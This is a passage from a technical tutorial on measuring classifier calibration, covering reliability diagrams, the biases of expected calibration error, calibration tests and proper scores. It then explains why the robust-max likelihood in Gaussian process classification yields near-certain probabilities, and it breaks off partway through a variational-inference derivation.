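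A typical overconfident model has its tallest histogram bars near 1, its accuracy line to the left of its confidence line, and its points in the reliability diagram below the diagonal. Guo and colleagues open by comparing two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For LeNet, an older five-layer network, the two lines nearly coincide and the diagram roughly follows the diagonal. The 110-layer ResNet is more accurate, but its mean confidence is well above its accuracy. The histogram shows this overall gap, and the diagram shows the confidence levels where it occurs.

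That comparison dates from 2017, and it isn't safe to assume that newer networks are overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the most recent image classifiers at the time were among the best calibrated.

For an underconfident model, the accuracy line in the histogram is to the right of the average confidence line, and the points in the reliability diagram lie above the diagonal. Chidambaram and Ge tested a vision transformer, a widely used type of image network, on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Temperature scaling moved its confidences even closer to 1 and reduced the ECE from 9.42% to 2.59%, while the accuracy stayed at 85.14%. Since raising the confidences brought them closer to the accuracy, the original network must have been mostly underconfident. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues also report underconfident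 networks and show that changing only the training loss can produce them.

A base-rate predictor produces one bar in the histogram and one point in the diagram. If three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the inputs, it always predicts the first class with confidence 0.5 and is right half the time. The point lies on the diagonal, and the two lines in the histogram coincide. The single bar shows that the model's confidence never varies, while the diagram alone could be mistaken for a good result with some empty bins.

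In Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues' experiments on SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits, one of the seven training methods in the main comparison had the lowest ECE, 0.57%, but an accuracy of only 19.59%. The accuracy was the same in all five runs, as one would expect if every network predicted the same digit for every image. Their proposed method had a higher ECE, 2.49%, and an accuracy of 97.25%.

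A classifier can produce a single bar on the diagonal and still predict classes well. Chidambaram and Ge replaced every confidence from their vision transformer with one constant, the network's accuracy on 10,000 separate images. The predicted classes didn't change, so accuracy on the 40,000 test images stayed at 85.14%, while the ECE dropped to 0.18%, lower than with any standard correction they tried. Anyone who looked only at accuracy and ECE would have picked this version, even though its confidence no longer helped separate likely mistakes from safe answers and its NLL rose from 0.65 to 1.45.

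### When nearly every prediction is close to 1

Some models assign a confidence near 1 to almost every prediction. The histogram then has one tall bar at the right edge, the diagram has only one well-filled bin, and the model's calibration depends almost entirely on the accuracy in that bin.

Suppose two three-class models always give their top class a probability of 0.99 and the other two classes 0.005 each, so their confidence histograms are identical. The first model works on classes that are easy to separate and is right 99% of the time. The second works on overlapping classes and is right 60% of the time. At 0.99 confidence, each model should make about 10 mistakes in 1,000 predictions, but the second makes 400 while the first makes 10.

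The NLL is 0.06 for the first model and 2.13 for the second. The second model scores worse than one that gives each class a probability of one third, which would have an NLL of 1.10, even though its top class is right more than half the time. If the overlap limits accuracy to 60%, a calibrated model that reached that limit would have a histogram much further to the left.

A histogram with most predictions near 1 is therefore not a problem in itself. Guo and colleagues trained a 152-layer network on SVHN that had an error rate of 1.98% and an ECE of 0.44% before any correction. Mean confidence can differ from accuracy by no more than the ECE, so with an accuracy of 98.02%, the network's mean confidence was at least 97.58%. For the mean to be that high, at least three quarters of the predictions must have had a confidence above 0.9.

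The scale of the plot makes such models hard to check by eye. At a mean confidence of 0.999 and an accuracy of 0.98, the point looks almost perfectly calibrated because it is less than 0.02 below the diagonal. But the model makes one error in 50 predictions, while its confidence implies one in 1,000. It helps to split the top bin further or to compare the error rates directly.

### Confidence or all the class probabilities?

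A confidence histogram, like the top-label diagram, is empty below 1/K. A histogram of all the class probabilities has K entries per input instead of one and can cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

The confidence histogram differs most from the histogram of all class probabilities when the model gives nearly all the probability for each input to one class. With 1,000 inputs and three classes, the confidence histogram has 1,000 entries, all in a single peak near 1. For the same predictions, the histogram of all class probabilities has 3,000 entries in two peaks, with 1,000 near 1 and 2,000 near 0.

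With many classes, the peak near 0 is a poor measure of how decisive a model is. A model that gives each of a hundred classes a probability of 0.01 is as uncertain as possible, yet all its probabilities are near 0. The mean line is also uninformative in such a plot, because the K probabilities for each input add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/K.

With two classes, people often plot only the probability of "yes". *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts* (2024) describes the histogram of a perfectly sharp forecast of a yes-or-no event as having two bars, at 0 and 1. A confidence histogram plots the probability of the predicted class instead, so a 2% chance of "yes" becomes 98% confidence in "no", and the two bars combine into one at 1. The word "sharp" isn't used consistently, because the paper on the Chinese energy sector applies it to a flat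 histogram.

Papers on classifiers also use "confidence" in both senses. *Class-Similarity Based Label Smoothing for Confidence Calibration* (2020) sorts the probabilities of all K classes into shared bins and calls each of them a confidence. This can greatly change the measured error. Suppose a model with a hundred classes always gives its top class 0.99, spreads the rest evenly, and is right 60% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other classes. The gap between its top-class confidence and its accuracy is 0.39. Averaged over all hundred probabilities per input, the gap is only 0.008, because 99 of them are tiny and off by very little.

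The same ambiguity affects the finding in *Multi-Class Gaussian Process Classification Made Conjugate* that the robust-max likelihood gives only probabilities close to 0 or 1. With three classes, the values near 0 must be the probabilities of classes the model did not choose, so a histogram of the largest probability would show only the peak near 1. Readers can tell which kind of histogram a paper shows by looking for bars entirely below 1/K, or by checking whether the counts add up to the number of inputs or to K times that number.

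## How much of an apparent miscalibration is real?

The points in a reliability diagram come from a limited number of predictions, so they scatter around the diagonal even when a model is perfectly calibrated. Binning can also hide real errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel when they are averaged within a bin. Both problems also affect the expected calibration error (ECE), which most papers use to summarize the diagram.

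### The expected calibration error

The ECE is the average of the bins' absolute gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the N predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{B} \frac{|B|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B) - \text{conf}(B)\big|$$

For the 1,000 predictions of the three-class model, the seven bins contribute, from left to right,

$$0.0015 + 0.001 + 0.003 + 0.007 + 0.011 + 0.021 + 0.048 = 0.0925$$

The model's mean confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.0895, slightly less than the ECE, because the lowest bin is underconfident. The six overconfident bins contribute 0.091 and the lowest bin contributes 0.0015. The ECE is the sum of these two numbers, and the overall gap is their difference.

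The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, 0.14 in this example. The class-wise calibration error is the average of the K ECEs computed from the classes' one-vs-rest diagrams. Some papers also use the root mean square of the gaps, which gives large gaps more weight and is 0.103 for the same table.

### Noise makes a perfect model look miscalibrated

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 50 predictions at confidence 0.7. On average 35 of them are right, but the count varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 3.2. The accuracy therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.065, and its average absolute gap from 0.7 is about 0.05. The ECE also uses absolute gaps, so chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling.

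The same calculation for all seven bins shows that a perfectly calibrated model with the example's confidences would have an average ECE of about 0.024 on 1,000 predictions, and its ECE would rarely exceed 0.04. The observed 0.0925 is therefore far too large to be due to chance. With only 100 predictions spread over the bins in the same way, the perfect model's ECE would average about 0.076, so an ECE of 0.09 would be very weak evidence of miscalibration. With equal-count bins, the ECE due to chance grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins and shrinks with the square root of the number of predictions.

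In the top bin the gap is many times larger than the noise, so chance enlarges it about as often as it shrinks it, and the ECE is about right on average. Subtracting 0.024 from 0.0925 would therefore underestimate the real miscalibration. Noise inflates the ECE mainly in bins where the true gap is small, which is why Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the bias to be worst for perfectly calibrated models. They simulated such a model a million times, with 200 predictions each time and confidences distributed like those of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. The usual estimate with 15 equal-width bins was systematically large, even though the true error was zero.

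The overall gap between mean confidence and accuracy doesn't have this problem, because it needs no bins and averages zero for a calibrated model. If the model in the example were calibrated, the gap would have a standard deviation of about 0.012, so the observed gap of 0.0895 is nearly eight standard deviations from zero. The gap is a good first check, although it misses errors that cancel between confidence levels.

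### Wide bins hide real errors

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example of errors that cancel inside one bin. A two-class model makes 450 predictions at confidence 0.52, all wrong, and 550 at 0.58, all right. Both groups fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where the mean confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. If each confidence had its own bin, the ECE would be 0.465.

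Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. They also showed that for any finite set of bins, there is a case where the binned error is zero and the true root-mean-square error is at least 0.49. Such cases are unlikely in practice because they need accuracy to jump up and down within each bin.

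They then looked for hidden error in a real 16-layer image classifier with an accuracy of 64.3% on ImageNet. They recalibrated it on 20,000 images, chose equal-count bins on another 5,000, and measured the error on the remaining 25,000. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as large with finer bins. Finer bins also pick up more noise, so an increase doesn't prove hidden error by itself, but they report that this increase was statistically significant.

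The two biases act in opposite directions, and changing the number of bins reduces one but increases the other. Roelofs and colleagues found that for each sample size there is a number of bins that minimizes the bias, and that this number grows with the sample size. But it also depends on the model's true accuracy at each confidence level, which is what the diagram is supposed to show.

### What this did to comparisons between methods

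Studies between 2019 and 2022 showed that these choices could decide which method looked best. Nixon and colleagues ranked eight ways of recalibrating one CIFAR-10 network by 32 versions of the calibration error, and the rankings differed widely. One method, which corrects each class's confidences separately, came first when the errors were computed per class and averaged as absolute gaps, but last when the same gaps were squared.

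They also corrected an ImageNet network by histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin. The ECE dropped to 0.0147, but the error computed separately for each class was 0.1810. They read this as miscalibration that the ECE had missed. Some of it probably was, but ImageNet's standard validation set has only 50 images per class, and if 50 predictions are spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model shows an error of about 0.14.

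Roelofs and colleagues tested how often the usual ECE picked the best of three recalibration methods, as judged by smooth curves fitted to the data. It did so for only 3 of 10 networks. Their own version of ECE, which uses equal-count bins and adds bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next, did so for 7 of 10. Equal-count bins gave less bias than equal-width bins with every estimator they tried.

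They also estimated how many predictions a test needs to detect miscalibration if it may raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Reliably detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500, the error had to exceed 10%. These figures are only a rough guide because the simulated confidences were spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas many real classifiers make most of their predictions with confidence near 1, where the noise is smaller.

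Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the bias may have affected the conclusions of Guo and colleagues' 2017 paper. It could well have affected conclusions about small differences between recalibration methods. It is less likely to explain the overconfidence of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, because the overall gap between the network's mean confidence and its accuracy does not depend on bins.

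### Correcting for the noise

Meteorologists had already worked out a correction for squared gaps. It subtracts from each bin's squared gap an estimate of the part due to chance:

$$\big(\text{conf}(B) - \text{acc}(B)\big)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}(B)\,\big(1 - \text{acc}(B)\big)}{|B| - 1}$$

In the example's lowest bin, the squared gap is 0.0009 and the correction is 0.0049. Subtracting the correction gives a negative number, so there is no evidence of miscalibration in that bin. In the top bin, the squared gap is 0.0144 and the correction is only 0.0003. Over all seven bins, the correction lowers the root-mean-square error from 0.103 to 0.095.

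Kumar and colleagues proved that with the correction, the number of predictions needed for a good estimate grows only with the square root of the number of bins, rather than with the number of bins itself. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) shows that the multi-class calibration loss is a sum of one term per class, so the correction also works class by class. But it can't recover errors that cancel within a bin.

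Binned estimates can miss miscalibration when overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. Kumar and colleagues avoided this by changing the model instead of the estimate. They fitted a smooth correction to the confidences, divided the corrected values into bins and made the model output each bin's average. Every prediction in a bin then has the same confidence, so errors at different confidence levels can't cancel there. On CIFAR-10, with 100 bins per class, this gave a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning. The drawback is that the confidences no longer distinguish between predictions in the same bin.

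### Intervals and consistency bars

A reliability diagram is easier to judge if it shows how far each point could have moved by chance. One way is to draw a binomial interval around each accuracy. For a bin with n predictions and accuracy a, the 95% interval is roughly

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

Jochen Bröcker and Leonard Smith proposed an alternative in 2007, called consistency bars. They assume that the model is calibrated and ask how far its points would then stray from the diagonal. For a top-label diagram, the procedure is:

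1. Draw N predictions at random from the N observed ones, with replacement.
2. Mark each as right with a probability equal to its confidence, ignoring the real labels.
3. Bin the simulated results and compute each bin's accuracy.
4. Repeat this many times, and draw a bar on the diagonal that covers the middle 95% of each bin's simulated accuracies.

The table applies both methods to the 1,000 predictions, with the bars calculated from the binomial formula instead of by simulation.

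| Mean confidence | Predictions | Accuracy | 95% interval around accuracy | 95% range if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 50 | 0.40 | 0.26–0.54 | 0.24–0.50 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 0.44 | 0.34–0.54 | 0.35–0.55 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 0.52 | 0.42–0.62 | 0.45–0.65 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 0.58 | 0.48–0.68 | 0.56–0.74 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 0.64 | 0.55–0.73 | 0.67–0.83 |
| 0.86 | 150 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.79 | 0.80–0.92 |
| 0.97 | 400 | 0.85 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.95–0.99 |

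By both methods, the model is overconfident in the top three bins, which hold 650 of the 1,000 predictions. The gaps in the other four bins could be due to chance. The model may still be miscalibrated there, because with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.65, a true accuracy of 0.58 would be hard to distinguish from 0.65.

With several bins, some points can fall outside their bars by chance. If seven bins each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, a perfectly calibrated model will have at least one about 30% of the time. One point slightly outside its bar is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, while three neighbouring points on the same side of the diagonal are much stronger evidence.

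### Testing calibration for several classes

The same resampling gives a test of the whole diagram. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose ECE is at least as large as the observed ECE.

This test can fail when it covers all the class probabilities. In *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019) tried it on 10,000 synthetic datasets, each with 250 predictions over ten classes, using an ECE for the full probability vector. The test rejected a perfectly calibrated model more often than the chosen error rate allowed. With more classes, the ECE of calibrated models rose further and the p-values became less reliable. This ECE bins whole probability vectors, so its bins hold far fewer predictions than those of a top-label diagram.

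Widmann and colleagues' alternative compares pairs of inputs and needs no bins. Each input has an error vector, made by writing the true class as a one and zeros and subtracting the predicted probabilities. For inputs i and j, with predictions **p** and labels **y**, they compute

$$h_{ij} = k(\mathbf{p}_i, \mathbf{p}_j)\;(\mathbf{y}_i - \mathbf{p}_i)\cdot(\mathbf{y}_j - \mathbf{p}_j)$$

where the kernel k is close to 1 when the two predictions are similar and close to 0 when they are very different.

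Suppose a model outputs (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for two inputs. If both belong to class 2, both error vectors are (−0.8, 0.9, −0.1), and their dot product is 1.46. If one belongs to class 1 and the other to class 2, the dot product is −0.24. For a calibrated model, these products average to zero. If the model is miscalibrated, inputs with similar predictions tend to have errors in the same direction, and the average is positive.

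The average over all pairs is an unbiased estimate of the squared kernel calibration error. With a suitable kernel, this error is zero only for a fully calibrated model. The error has no natural unit, so Widmann and colleagues turn it into a p-value. Their guaranteed bounds on the p-value were too loose to detect much miscalibration. Their large-sample approximations gave about the right rate of false alarms for the calibrated model and were good at detecting miscalibration in two others. *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) extends the method to any model that predicts probabilities and adds faster estimators that don't compare every pair.

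A calibration test alone can't determine whether the miscalibration matters. No real model is perfectly calibrated, so with enough data the test will reject the hypothesis of perfect calibration even when the errors are trivial.

### An estimate that errs on the low side

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate the size of the error without bins. They fit a recalibration function on part of the data and measure on the rest how well it corrects the model. For the top label, the estimate is

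$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} s_i\,(r_i - \hat{p}_i)$$

where p̂ᵢ is the confidence, rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and sᵢ is +1 if the recalibration function would raise the confidence and −1 if it would lower it.

The ordinary ECE can be written in this form, with one sign per bin, chosen after seeing the results so that the bin's contribution is positive. In the example's lowest bin, slightly more predictions were right than the confidences implied, so the sign is +1 and the surplus counts as error. In V-ECE, the sign must come from other data. If the surplus was due to chance, that sign will be wrong about half the time, and the contributions will average out to zero.

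A wrong sign can only lower the expected result, so V-ECE averaged over repeated samples never exceeds the true calibration error, however poor the recalibration function is. A single estimate can still be too high by chance. The guarantee also weakens slightly because Berta and colleagues replace negative estimates with zero, which can raise the average above the true error by an amount comparable to the sampling noise.

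No unbiased estimator of calibration error exists, even when the model always says 0.5 for a yes-or-no event. If the true chance of "yes" is θ, the calibration error is |θ − 0.5|, which has a corner at 0.5. The expected value of any estimate based on n labels is a polynomial in θ. Polynomials have no corners, so the expected value can't equal the error for every θ.

To test V-ECE, Berta and colleagues took the predictions of 344 classifiers on tabular data and drew new labels from known probabilities, so they could compute the true error exactly. For the 168 classifiers with 3 to 26 classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators of the error in the whole probability vector. It overestimated the error in 5–10% of the trials, but its estimate was typically about 72% of the true error when measured in absolute gaps, and 30% when measured in squared gaps. The one older multi-class method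 in the comparison, which uses kernel smoothing, overestimated the error in 99% of the trials.

The advantage was smaller with two classes. For absolute gaps, ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was statistically tied with the standard version of V-ECE. A top-label diagram also reduces to a yes-or-no question, so equal-count bins may be good enough there if the test set is large. The benchmark is limited because another model supplied the "true" probabilities, and because image and text classifiers may be miscalibrated in different ways.

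### Why the ECE can't rank models

Even a perfect estimate of the expected calibration error (ECE) would not show which model is better, since a model that always predicts the class base rates has an ECE close to zero.

Proper scores such as the Brier score and the NLL avoid this problem, and each splits into parts that explain the result. The simplest case is the Brier score of the confidence alone, (p̂ᵢ − rᵢ)² averaged over the predictions. With ā for the overall accuracy, and if all predictions in a bin have the same confidence, it equals

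$$\bar{a}(1-\bar{a}) \;-\; \sum_B \frac{|B|}{N}\big(\text{acc}(B)-\bar{a}\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_B \frac{|B|}{N}\big(\text{conf}(B)-\text{acc}(B)\big)^2$$

The first term is the score of a model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy. The second is the improvement from distinguishing likely mistakes from likely correct answers, and the third is the penalty for miscalibration. The table compares the three-class model with two alternatives that predict the same classes.

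| Confidence stated | ECE | Starting score | Gain from telling cases apart | Cost of miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.0925 | 0.215 | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.201 |
| Always 0.686 | 0 | 0.215 | 0 | 0 | 0.215 |
| The accuracy of its bin | 0 | 0.215 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.190 |

The constant confidence has a lower ECE than the model and the same ECE as the corrected version. It has the worst Brier score of the three because the model's confidences, though too high, still carry useful information. Correcting them removes the overconfidence and keeps that information.

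According to Berta and colleagues, Bröcker showed in 2009 that every proper score can be split in a similar way. On the ten-input test set used earlier, separating two groups of inputs improves the model's NLL by 0.22 compared with the base rates, but the model's wrong probabilities worsen the NLL by 0.29.

The total score is computed without bins, so it has none of the biases described above. But its calibration part has to be estimated, which is difficult for the same reasons as estimating the ECE.

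A correction can improve one score and worsen the other. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's two-class experiments, isotonic recalibration improved the Brier score by 3.74% on average but slightly worsened the NLL. This may be because isotonic regression can output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and the NLL penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does.

### What a calibration report should state

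A bare statement that "the ECE was 3%" could describe a well-calibrated model with few test cases or a poorly calibrated one with wide bins. To be interpretable, a report should give:

- **The notion of calibration.** Resin and colleagues warn that this choice directly affects the error estimate. They suggest combining the top-label check with two cheap ones, although nobody has yet tried the combination in practice. One compares each class's average probability with its overall frequency, and the other checks that whenever the model names a class, that class is the most common one among those inputs.
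- **The formula.** "MCE" means maximum calibration error in most papers but marginal, or class-wise, calibration error in Kumar and colleagues'. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that "static calibration error" means one thing in Nixon and colleagues' paper and another in widely used code.
- **The bins.** Readers need the number of bins and whether they have equal widths or equal counts. It also helps to show that the conclusion survives a different number.
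- **The sample size and the uncertainty.** This includes the number of held-out predictions, intervals or consistency bars in the diagram, and the ECE that a calibrated model would show by chance.
- **A proper score and the accuracy**, next to those of the base-rate predictor.

For the three-class model, such a report might read: "On 1,000 held-out predictions, the accuracy was 68.6% and the top-label ECE was 0.0925, using bins of width 0.1, seven of which were occupied. A calibrated model with the same confidences would have an average ECE of about 0.024. The model was clearly overconfident at confidences above 0.7, but it is unclear from these data whether it was also overconfident below that. The Brier score of its confidence was 0.201, compared with 0.215 for a constant confidence." The report should also include the NLL over all three classes, which requires the full probability vectors.

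## Why does the robust-max likelihood push probabilities towards 0 and 1?

In Gaussian process classification, the choice of likelihood can by itself make a model overconfident. The robust-max likelihood gives the class with the highest latent score a probability close to 1 and every other class a probability close to 0, however small the difference between the scores. The model can predict an intermediate probability only while it is uncertain which score is highest, and training data soon remove that uncertainty, even where the classes overlap.

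### How Gaussian process classification works

A GP classifier has one latent function per class. The value of the function f_k at an input x is the latent score of class k for that input. GPflow's *Multiclass classification*, a page in the documentation of a Python library for GP models, describes how such a model would generate labels:

1. Draw K functions, one per class, independently from a GP prior.
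2. At each input, turn the K scores into K probabilities.
3. Draw a label with those probabilities.

The GP prior determines which functions are plausible before the model has any labels, using a covariance function that sets how closely the scores at two inputs are related. A common choice gives the scores at two inputs a distance d apart a correlation of exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is the length-scale. With ℓ = 1, the correlation is 0.995 for inputs 0.1 apart and 0.01 for inputs 3 apart. The scores therefore change smoothly and are nearly constant within a small region.

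Training combines the prior with the N labels by Bayes' rule. The result is the posterior, a distribution over the functions given the labels:

$$p(f \mid y) = \frac{1}{p(y)}\; p(f)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid f(x_i))$$

The posterior gives most weight to functions that are plausible under the prior and make the observed labels probable. The K functions are independent in the prior, but the likelihood makes them dependent in the posterior, as Hensman, Matthews and colleagues (2015) note in *MCMC for Variationally Sparse Gaussian Processes*. For example, observing label A is evidence that A's function value is higher than B's, but it doesn't determine either value.

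To predict the label at a new input x\*, the model averages the likelihood over the posterior:

$$p(y_* = k \mid x_*, y) = \int p(y_* = k \mid f_*)\; p(f_* \mid y)\; df_*$$

where f\* stands for the K scores at x\*. Williams and Barber (1998), in *Bayesian Classification with Gaussian Processes*, describe the same calculation as integrating the latent values out of the product of the prior and a "noise model", which is their name for the likelihood.

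These integrals have exact solutions in regression with Gaussian noise but not in classification with a softmax, so the standard classifier needs an approximation. *Simplex-to-Euclidean Bijection for Conjugate and Calibrated Multiclass Gaussian Process Classification* (Williams, Tetali and colleagues, 2026) lists variational inference, the Laplace approximation and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws random samples from the posterior.

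### The robust-max rule and its purpose

Hernández-Lobato, Hernández-Lobato and Dupont, in *Robust Multi-Class Gaussian Process Classification*, proposed the robust-max likelihood in 2011. They assume that a label normally names the class with the highest score. With a small probability ε, however, the label is a random draw in which all K classes are equally likely. This gives

$$p(y = k \mid f) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K & \text{if class } k \text{ has the highest score} \\ \varepsilon/K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

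The top class gets the extra ε/K because a random draw can also select it. With three classes and ε = 0.001, the top class has a probability of 0.99933 and each of the others has 0.00033. The scores 2, 1 and 0 give these values, and so do the scores 1.001, 1 and 0. A softmax would turn the first set of scores into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Hensman and colleagues and GPflow use a variant that gives the top class probability 1 − ε and each of the others ε/(K−1). In the variant, ε is the probability of a wrong label, while in the original it is the probability of a random label, which may be right. The two forms are equivalent once ε is rescaled. For three classes, 0.001 in the variant corresponds to 0.0015 in the original. The calculations below use the original.

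Robust-max was designed to stop mislabelled training points from distorting the fit. According to Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, most earlier GP classifiers either ruled out label errors or allowed them only near the boundary between two classes, where the top scores are close together. An error far from the boundary was then so improbable that fitting the model would distort its functions to avoid one.

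Suppose someone has labelled a typical cat photograph "dog", and the model's cat score is 20 above its dog score, with "fox" far below both. Under a softmax, this label contributes about −20 to the log-likelihood. Halving the gap improves the contribution to −10, so the wrong label can strongly influence the functions even though the predicted class there hasn't changed. Under robust-max, the contribution is log(0.00033), or −8.0, whatever the gap, and it improves only if the boundary moves past the photograph. The likelihood thus depends on how many training labels the functions get wrong, not on how far those examples are from the boundary.

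Hernández-Lobato and colleagues give each training point a yes-or-no variable that records whether its label was a random draw. The posterior probability of "yes" can help someone find labels worth checking.

Robust-max also simplifies the computation. With a softmax, each class probability depends on all K scores, which leads to integrals over K dimensions. Robust-max requires only the probability that one score exceeds all the others, which is a one-dimensional integral when the scores are independent Gaussians. *Multi-Class Gaussian Process Classification Made Conjugate* describes this change of likelihood as one of the advances that scaled multi-class GP classification to large datasets.

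### Where an intermediate probability can come from

Averaging the robust-max likelihood over the posterior gives a simple formula for a new input:

$$p(y_* = k \mid x_*, y) = \frac{\varepsilon}{K} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_k$$

where π_k is the posterior probability that class k has the highest score at x\*. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues approximate the posterior of the scores by independent Gaussians with means m_k and variances v_k, so that

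$$\pi_k = \int \mathcal{N}(u \mid m_k, v_k)\prod_{j\neq k}\Phi\!\left(\frac{u-m_j}{\sqrt{v_j}}\right)du$$

Here u runs over the possible values of class k's score, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, gives the probability that another class's score is below u. They also learn ε from the data and use its posterior mean in the prediction.

The formula allows any probability between ε/K and 1 − ε + ε/K, but a robust-max model gives a class a probability of 0.6 only if π_k is about 0.6, which means that it is uncertain which score is highest. Suppose A's mean score is 0.5 above B's, and C's score is far below both. The table shows how the probability of A depends on the variance of the scores, with ε = 0.001.

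| Variance of each score | Probability that A's score is highest | Stated probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.005 | above 0.999999 | 0.9993 |

The mean scores are the same in every row, but as the variance shrinks, the predicted probability approaches 0.9993. With a softmax, it would approach 0.62, the value for a known gap of 0.5 between the scores. Low variance in the scores therefore pushes the robust-max probability close to 1, even where a softmax would leave the label uncertain.

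A robust-max model can't make up for this by shrinking the gaps between its scores, because the likelihood depends only on their order. Multiplying all scores by a thousand leaves it unchanged. In GPflow's example, where each label is always the class with the highest score, training raised the variance parameter of the latent functions from 1 to about 136,000. The variance of a small independent noise term was fixed at 0.01, so the noise became negligible next to the scores.

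Far from any training data, the posterior stays close to the prior. With three classes, each then gets a probability of about one third. Robust-max models are also uncertain near a boundary, where two mean scores cross. Elsewhere, it takes few labels to determine the order of the scores, as the next example shows.

### Twelve labels against eight

This worked example uses the definitions above and is not a published experiment. A small region contains 20 training inputs, 12 with label A and 8 with label B. The true class probabilities throughout the region are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. The latent functions have no added noise and are nearly constant over the region, so the same class has the highest score at all 20 inputs. The prior treats the three classes alike, and ε is 0.001.

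This leaves only three possibilities.

| Class with the highest score | Likelihood of the 20 labels | Relative to A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99933¹² × 0.00033⁸ | 1 |
| B | 0.99933⁸ × 0.00033¹² | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| C | 0.00033²⁰ | about 10⁻⁴² |

To compare A with B, divide the first likelihood by the second. Eight of the factors of each kind cancel, which leaves

$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K}{\varepsilon/K}\right)^{12-8} = 2998^4 \approx 8\times 10^{13}$$

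All three classes had the same prior probability, so these are also the posterior odds that A rather than B has the highest score. The probability that A has the highest score is practically 1, and the model gives A a probability of 0.9993 at new inputs in the region, where the true probability is 0.6.

The expected NLL on new inputs is

$$-0.6\log(0.99933) - 0.4\log(0.00033) \approx 3.2$$

A model that gave the true probabilities would have a loss of 0.67, and a uniform guess would have a loss of 1.10. The loss on any single input cannot exceed 8.0, which limits the damage.

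None of the three possibilities describes the region well, because each implies that one class accounts for 99.93% of the labels. Bayes' rule favours the one that fits least badly. If A has the highest score, the eight B labels must all be random draws, although only about 0.01 random labels other than A are expected among 20. If B has the highest score, twelve labels must be random draws, which is far less probable still.

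The posterior odds depend on the difference between the two counts, not their ratio. A region with 602 A labels and 598 B labels has the same odds as one with 12 and 8, although its labels are split almost evenly. One extra label for either class is enough for a confidence of 0.999. Only a tie, such as 10 against 10, gives A and B a probability of about one half each.

More data make the problem worse, because the expected difference between the counts grows with the number of labels. Among regions with 20 labels where A's true share is 0.6, B outnumbers A in about 13%, and the model is then almost certain of B, the less common class. The counts tie in another 12%, and the model predicts A in the rest. Excluding ties, its confidence is about 0.999 and its accuracy is 57%, so a reliability diagram would show a point far below the diagonal.

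Under a softmax model with the same nearly constant scores, the likelihood of the 20 labels would instead be p_A¹² p_B⁸, which is highest when p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.4. More labels would concentrate the posterior around the true probabilities.

The example depends on the functions being smooth and noise-free. If the length-scale is short compared with the distances between inputs, B's score can be highest in a small area around each B label, and the model stays uncertain between training points. Independent noise on the scores also makes the predictions less extreme, which Hensman and colleagues credit to earlier work by Girolami and Rogers.

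### The same region under variational inference

The calculation above used the exact posterior, which is usually out of reach for a full dataset. Variational inference replaces the exact posterior with an approximation q from a simpler family, usually Gaussian. It chooses the q that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(y_i \mid f(x_i))\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior})$$

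The sum is the data term, which is high when q places high probability on scores that make the labels probable. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much q differs from the prior and acts as a penalty.

The robust-max log-likelihood has only two possible values, so its average over q is easy to write down. For an input with label k, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y = k \mid f)] = \pi_k \log\!\left(1-\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\right) + (1-\pi_k)\log\frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

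where π_k is now the probability under q that class k has the highest score. Hensman and colleagues give the corresponding formula for their variant, although a misprint puts log ε where log(1 − ε) belongs.

This expression is linear in π_k, and that determines where its maximum lies. The next step is again a worked calculation. In the region with 12 A labels and 8 B labels, suppose C has no chance of being highest, so that π_B = 1 − π_A. The average data term per label is then

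$$-4.80 + 1.60\,\pi_A$$

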